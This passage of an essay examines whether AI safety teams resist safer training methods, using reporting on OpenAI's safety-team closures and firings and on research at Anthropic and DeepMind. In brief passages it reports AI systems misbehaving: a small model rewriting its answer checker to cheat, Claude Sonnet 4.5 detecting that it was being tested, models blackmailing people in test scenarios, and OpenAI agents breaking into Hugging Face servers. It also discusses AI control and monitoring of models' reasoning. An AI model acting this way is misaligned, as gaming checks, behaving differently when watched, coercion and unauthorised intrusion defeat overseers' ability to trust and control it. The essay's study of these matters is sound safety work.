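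The case against doing the research at all is much weaker. Small experiments on open models endanger nobody directly, and they are the only way to find out which tools still work after training. A critic could sincerely refuse a trial for fear that a successful technique would tempt companies to use it too early, and the trial question would wrongly make that critic look suspicious. But if hiding is as likely as the critics think, careful experiments would also provide the best evidence that companies shouldn't use the technique.

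There is no good sign of self-protection here. Opposing a change counts as blocking only if there is reason to think the change beneficial, and nobody has yet shown that training on internals makes models safer. The interests involved don't fit the political replacement effect very well either. An interpretability team inside an AI developer would probably gain influence if its tools became part of training, so the team best placed to object to the method has a selfish reason to support it. The argument has also taken place in essays and forum threads, where nobody could use a position inside a company to keep the method out, so it is little evidence of how a safety team would behave if its own staff and chips were at risk.

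A suitable trial wouldn't need to be large. *Steering RL Training* provides an open test bed in which Qwen3-4B, a small model, is trained to solve programming problems. In every run, the model learned within about 80 to 100 training steps to overwrite the function that checks its answers, and went on to cheat 79 percent of the time in evaluation. Researchers can add penalties based on the model's internals or its outputs, then measure how often it cheats and how well it programs.

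To answer the critics, they would also have to check whether a tool not used in training still detects the cheating that remains. If it did, and if it also detected both cheating and deception in much larger models, the critics should change their minds. Anyone who still objected without naming another failure to look for would deserve more suspicion than the critics do now.

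## What the public record of AI developers shows

Nobody in the argument over Goodfire's proposal could stop a company from using it. A safety team inside an AI developer might be able to, but the best-known conflicts over such teams at OpenAI are about how many chips a team gets or whether the company keeps it. None is a documented case of a safety team obstructing a safer training method to protect itself.

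The hypothesis therefore rests on the model and on evidence from other industries. The lack of a known case is weak evidence against it, because a case would be hard to see from outside.

### Why a case could stay hidden

In 2024 it emerged that OpenAI made departing employees sign an agreement that barred them from criticising the company or even acknowledging the agreement. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reports that employees could lose their vested shares for breaking the agreement and would lose them for refusing to sign. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he hadn't known about the provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it and that the company was rewriting its paperwork. Soon afterwards, current and former employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, which VentureBeat printed in full, calling for a right to warn the public about the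 technology.

Blocking by a safety team would be harder to expose than a quarrel with executives, because a witness would have to know the team's motive. A researcher whose method the team rejected as immature might suspect self-protection but couldn't show it. Executives who found out would have little reason to announce it. Kahn's sources were people familiar with a safety team's work, and such people are unlikely to volunteer that the team blocked a method.

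Suppose that each case of blocking had a 5 percent chance of becoming public. The chance that none became public would then be about 60 percent for ten cases and about 10 percent for 45 cases. On that assumption, the absence of public cases makes routine blocking unlikely but provides almost no evidence about whether blocking happens occasionally.

The true chance that a case becomes public may be higher. Half a dozen people told Kahn about rejected requests for chips, even though some feared for their jobs or shares. If each case had a 25 percent chance of becoming public, the chance that all of ten cases would stay hidden is about 6 percent.

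### Chips that never arrived

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI systems more intelligent than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. Kahn's sources said the team never got close to that. OpenAI revised its chip budgets every quarter, and researchers who needed more in between could ask for extra capacity, but leadership routinely turned down the team's requests. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker later put the team's share at 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware.

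One source told Kahn that nobody had defined the promise. It could have meant 5 percent in each of four years, or 1 to 2 percent for three years and most of the total in the fourth. On the second reading, which is more favorable to OpenAI, the company hadn't yet broken the promise when it closed the team, though the team still lacked the chips for its more ambitious ideas.

The sources also disagreed about the cause. Five said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Ilya Sutskever, who led the team with Jan Leike, voted as a board member to dismiss Altman. Another said it went back to the team's first days. Sutskever never returned to work after Altman's reinstatement, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments over chips. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was reassigning them.

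Superalignment was a challenger here, because it was working on a possible successor to human feedback. In December 2023 it published experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, writes in *What just happened?* (2026) that Leike and two other pioneers of human feedback had justified the method as a first step towards better ways of supervising AI. If anyone at OpenAI held back a successor to human feedback in those months, it was the executives who declined the team's requests for chips. Two of them, Bob McGrew and Mira Murati, didn't respond to Kahn, so we don't know their reasons, but they may have thought that a product needed the chips more.

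### More closures, and an argument for them

By February 2026 OpenAI had also disbanded its Mission Alignment team and moved its seven employees elsewhere, as Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports. The company created the team in 2024 to promote its stated mission of making artificial general intelligence benefit all of humanity. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became OpenAI's "chief futurist", and has since left, according to The Next Web.

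The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team. OpenAI disputes this, but not the newspaper's description of the new arrangement. Senior staff in existing teams now handle biological and cyber risks separately, and OpenAI says they report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Nobody appears to have lost a job. Dylan Scandinaro, who joined from Anthropic in February to run Preparedness, moved to work on self-improving AI after about five months.

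Safety leaders at OpenAI have little job security, partly because senior staff there in general have little. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) notes that the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left after less than a year. But The Next Web cites a count of twelve executives who had left OpenAI by August, and the chief revenue officer announced her departure eight months into the job.

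Closing a safety team may make a company safer. Hyperdimensional's *On AI Alignment and 'Superalignment'*, a May 2024 essay, argues that a separate safety team easily turns into an internal watchdog whose warnings engineers learn to discount. Safety staff had raised the faults that later destroyed the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia, and NASA ignored them, partly because it treated safety as a formality. A reader replied that OpenAI's Superalignment team was a research project, not a watchdog, which seems right. The argument fits OpenAI's Preparedness team better, since that team assessed models for catastrophic risks.

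Spreading safety work across the engineering teams would also leave no safety department with its own position to protect. But whoever runs the current training method on those teams could still have the same reason to protect it.

### The dismissals of October 2026

On 2 October 2026, Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported that the three researchers may have shared some material with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI gave its account publicly a week later, and ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both that account and the researchers'.

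OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out, and gave no further details of what the three had done.

The researchers replied in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in their own posts. Korbak reported being told that the firing was over how Korbak had communicated with METR, the evaluator OpenAI had brought in after OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI development. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni had been working on OpenAI's commitments to keep its models monitorable, and the letter says Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead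 of its near-term corporate interests.

Both accounts could be partly true. People can break a confidentiality rule while doing safety work in good faith, and a company can enforce such a rule more strictly against employees it finds troublesome. Outsiders can't tell how much of each account is true without knowing what the investigation found.

Neither side describes a dispute over a training method. However, Korbak and Balesni led the paper on monitoring models' written reasoning, so OpenAI has lost two prominent defenders of keeping that reasoning readable. The three also fear that communications about their dismissals have discouraged open disagreement. If so, an employee who saw a team blocking a better method would be less likely to speak up.

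### How weak are these teams?

In the model, weak incumbents adopt improvements and half-secure ones resist them. A safety team is weaker in this sense the more easily executives could replace it to get a better method. OpenAI's safety teams look weak from its record, but nothing in these accounts suggests that OpenAI closed a team to get a better method.

If the risk of closure is the same whatever a team recommends, it does not affect the team's decision. The same is true of an equal risk of losing to competitors. A team that would otherwise block a method therefore still blocks it.

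These teams also had little to lose if a new training method replaced an old one, since none of them seems to have run a method that OpenAI's products depended on. Superalignment did research, Mission Alignment promoted the company's mission, and Preparedness assessed risks and designed ways to contain them.

The people who run human feedback are in a stronger position. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, said of one of its early chatbots, in a remark quoted by Ngo, "You needed RLHF [reinforcement learning from human feedback] to build a real chatbot". Executives could replace a team with that knowledge, but it would be expensive. Such a team is probably half-secure, which makes it more likely to block safer training methods than any team OpenAI has closed.

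Someone who watched OpenAI refuse chips to a research team and then disband it could conclude that running part of the product is the best protection available, and become less willing to give that part up. This is speculation, but it is at least as plausible as the idea that insecurity makes people welcome change.

### Teams that gave up their own methods

Some teams have publicly abandoned their own methods. Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results from using sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. These tools break a network's internal activity into many components in the hope that each will represent one recognisable concept. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith, Nanda and colleagues, announced a wider change of strategy. Over the previous year, the team had moved from "ambitious reverse-engineering" of networks to problems that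 developers need to solve for advanced AI to go well.

In a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda gave an example that had influenced it. Anthropic's tests seemed to show that Claude Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved, but the model had detected that it was being tested. Anthropic's interpretability researchers studied this awareness, the kind of immediate problem Nanda wanted the team to work on.

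The team's willingness to abandon part of its own research is evidence of openness, but it lost little by the change. The same people kept working in the same field, so γ was close to 1 and the model would predict no resistance. Sparse autoencoders are also research tools, and setting them aside made nobody's models less safe.

A case at Anthropic is closer to the hypothesis, because the company had already used the method in products. Before turning to documents about well-behaved AI, Kutasov and colleagues tried the obvious way to stop a model from blackmailing people in tests, which was to train it on examples of good behaviour in similar scenarios. They generated tens of thousands of these scenarios, but training on about 10,000 examples reduced the rate of misaligned choices only from 22 to 15 percent. When they had the model write the examples under instructions that encouraged it to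 reason about its values, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and a larger set reduced it to about 1 percent.

They then tried conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. These looked nothing like the tests, yet 3 million tokens of them worked as well as 85 million tokens of the imitation tests. Most of the benefit came from having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution. Without that step, the rate was 19 percent.

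Anthropic trained two production models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on the imitation tests. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than later models did. By May 2026, Anthropic had not trained any other production model on them, and the team had published the figures that showed why. This is the opposite of blocking a replacement, although here too the same people ran the replacement.

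Every production model from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards has been trained with the new methods, which were already in use when Kutasov and colleagues published them. A company can adopt a method this quickly when the people who develop it also help decide how the company trains its models.

Anthropic's interpretability team has also changed its priorities. It used to aim for a full understanding of how networks work, but now favours research likely to help within about 6 to 18 months, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning. Lindsey also says that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

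This is a frank assessment of the company's own training, seven months after Kutasov and colleagues reported methods that generalise well. It isn't against Lindsey's interests, though, because Anthropic needs its interpretability team more if it can't rely on training. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Anthropic's Evan Hubinger, who posts as evhub (2025), considers current models fairly well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. His view isn't against his interests either, because an unsolved problem is a reason to keep a safety team.

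A selfish motive is harder to find when researchers publish evidence that AI can do their own job. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent training methods against ten problems, including deception and sycophancy. Twenty-eight experienced researchers spent up to eight hours each on the same benchmarks, and their methods did worse than the agents' best. Giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't help.

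However, the three did this work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, so they probably had no department to lose. Leike has more at stake, yet in *Alignment is not solved* he welcomes the prospect of an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one. But junior staff have more reason to fear automation than a research leader, who may gain from it because someone has to direct the automated researchers.

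### Other reasons for slow adoption

If a developer takes a year to adopt a published method, the most likely reasons are training schedules and chip budgets, not anyone protecting their position. Data filtering, for example, costs little, but engineers have to set it up before pretraining begins. A company that has just finished pretraining must wait for its next large run or pay for another one. Where executives set chip budgets quarterly, as at OpenAI, even a test may have to wait for the next budget.

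A method may also fit badly with a company's systems. Kutasov and colleagues warn that other developers may run into undocumented details of Anthropic's set-up, and that other base models may respond differently.

Promising results can also mislead. Training on imitation tests reduced Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate almost to zero, but an executive would have been right to hold out for evidence from unfamiliar situations.

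Kutasov and colleagues experimented mainly on Anthropic's smaller models and have no systematic evidence about how their methods scale with model size, although the methods seemed to help in larger production models. The automated researchers' methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large as the one the agents had trained. That is encouraging, but O'Brien and colleagues' filtering experiment used a model with 6.9 billion weights, and a model 4.7 times as large would have only about 32 billion.

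High cost or weak evidence should delay a method no matter which team would run it, while blocking should delay only methods that would take work away from the current team. A company could check its own records to see whether, among methods of similar cost and promise, those that belonged to another team waited longer. Anthropic quickly adopted its own safety team's methods, but we would expect that under either explanation. A cheap, well-tested method from elsewhere in the company that sat unused for a year would be much more informative.

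### Whom the developer is trying to satisfy

A developer can also pass over a better method because it is trying to please someone who can't recognise that the method is better. Buck Shlegeris describes this possibility in Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*. The model assumes that a developer will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety, and will choose the measures that reduce risk most for the usefulness lost.

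Shlegeris thinks this describes a developer that shares the safety researchers' concerns but is in a hurry, perhaps because a reckless competitor is a year behind. It can also describe a less concerned developer whose safety-minded employees have leverage, for instance because they could threaten to quit. The company limits the total burden of the changes it will accept, and the employees choose which changes to request. Because they know the company from inside, they can ask for the most effective measures and check that the company carries them out.

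The model fails when the pressure comes from people with different beliefs or priorities, such as regulators, the public or poorly informed staff. The developer then looks for the cheapest way to satisfy them. Suppose two training methods cost the same, but one removes three times as much risk and only specialists can confirm that it works. A developer bargaining with its own safety researchers would choose the more effective method. A developer that has to convince an outside auditor might choose the weaker one because the auditor can check it.

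Shlegeris expects both situations to arise and thinks the one with outside pressure is plausibly more important. In that case, some good methods will go unused even though no safety team opposed them. Outside pressure could also favour the existing method because auditors already know it.

The favourable case depends on the employees asking for whatever is safest. A team that wanted to protect its position would use its leverage to ask for its own method, and the developer could then put all the resources it allows for safety into the wrong method. Shlegeris doesn't discuss this possibility, but it is how the political replacement effect would apply to the argument.

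Shlegeris's conclusion suits Redwood, which works on AI control, meaning measures that limit the damage a model can do even if it is misaligned. Shlegeris favours control partly because outsiders can evaluate it more reliably than alignment. A reader replied that models are getting better at hacking, which could make easily implemented control techniques much less effective.

### Ngo's charge against alignment researchers

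Ngo accuses alignment researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic of spending a decade making AI more powerful while describing the work as safety. This is mostly the opposite of blocking, despite some resemblance. Ngo's main example is training on human feedback, which its pioneers presented as a step towards safe AI and which became the technique that turned language models into products. OpenAI found that raters preferred answers from a model with 1.3 billion weights trained on human feedback to answers from a model with 175 billion weights trained without it.

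Ngo also recalls WebGPT, a project that taught a model to browse the internet. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, argued that a model that could look things up would be more honest, and several researchers who cared about alignment joined the project. WebGPT became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT.

Researchers also argued that rapid progress now would leave less room for a sudden and more dangerous jump later. Ngo thinks such arguments are flexible enough to justify almost anything people already want to do. They often wanted a role with a lot of influence, and such roles tend to come with "money and prestige and proximity to power". Ngo admits that this was a large part of the reason for joining OpenAI in 2021.

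Ngo worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI and is a good source on who worked on what. The claims about motive are weaker, because Ngo can't tell which researchers were sincere and has withdrawn one example after seeing new evidence, an accusation that Dario Amodei was unwilling to hold back an influential paper. Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer training with human feedback, has argued that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect without it. Ngo rejects this because raters preferred a smaller model trained with human feedback to a larger one, but reports Beth Barnes's objection that this comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, since OpenAI had trained the smaller model to please those same raters.

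One researcher replied to Ngo that nobody gets credit for restraint. In early 2023 the researcher's group, ACS, saw several ways to get more out of language models and deliberately published nothing about them. It then had trouble keeping staff and raising money. Another commenter said that a job making AI more capable would pay ten times as much, but that not dying was worth more than a few million dollars. The first researcher doubted that most people choose so consciously, and argued that their beliefs shift until the rewarding option looks harmless or even helpful, and that intelligent people just produce better justifications for it.

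Ngo's charge differs from blocking because the researchers promoted a method that brought them influence, rather than keeping out one that would have reduced it. Many of them also seem to have believed their own arguments, and a sincere mistake doesn't count as blocking.

Ngo remarks that the promised successor to human feedback never really arrived, which is the closest Ngo comes to describing a blocked method. Anthropic replaced more and more of the human raters' work with judgements by AI models, and Ngo knows of only two attempts at OpenAI to find a more principled approach, neither of which went far. But Ngo doesn't accuse the people who ran human feedback of keeping a successor out, and the refused requests for chips that Kahn describes could more simply explain at least part of the delay.

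If Ngo is right about motives, it is more plausible that self-interest could bias a safety team's judgement. But for much of the period Ngo describes, the rewards went to people who developed new methods and got them into products, so that bias would have made a team more eager to adopt a new method than to resist one.
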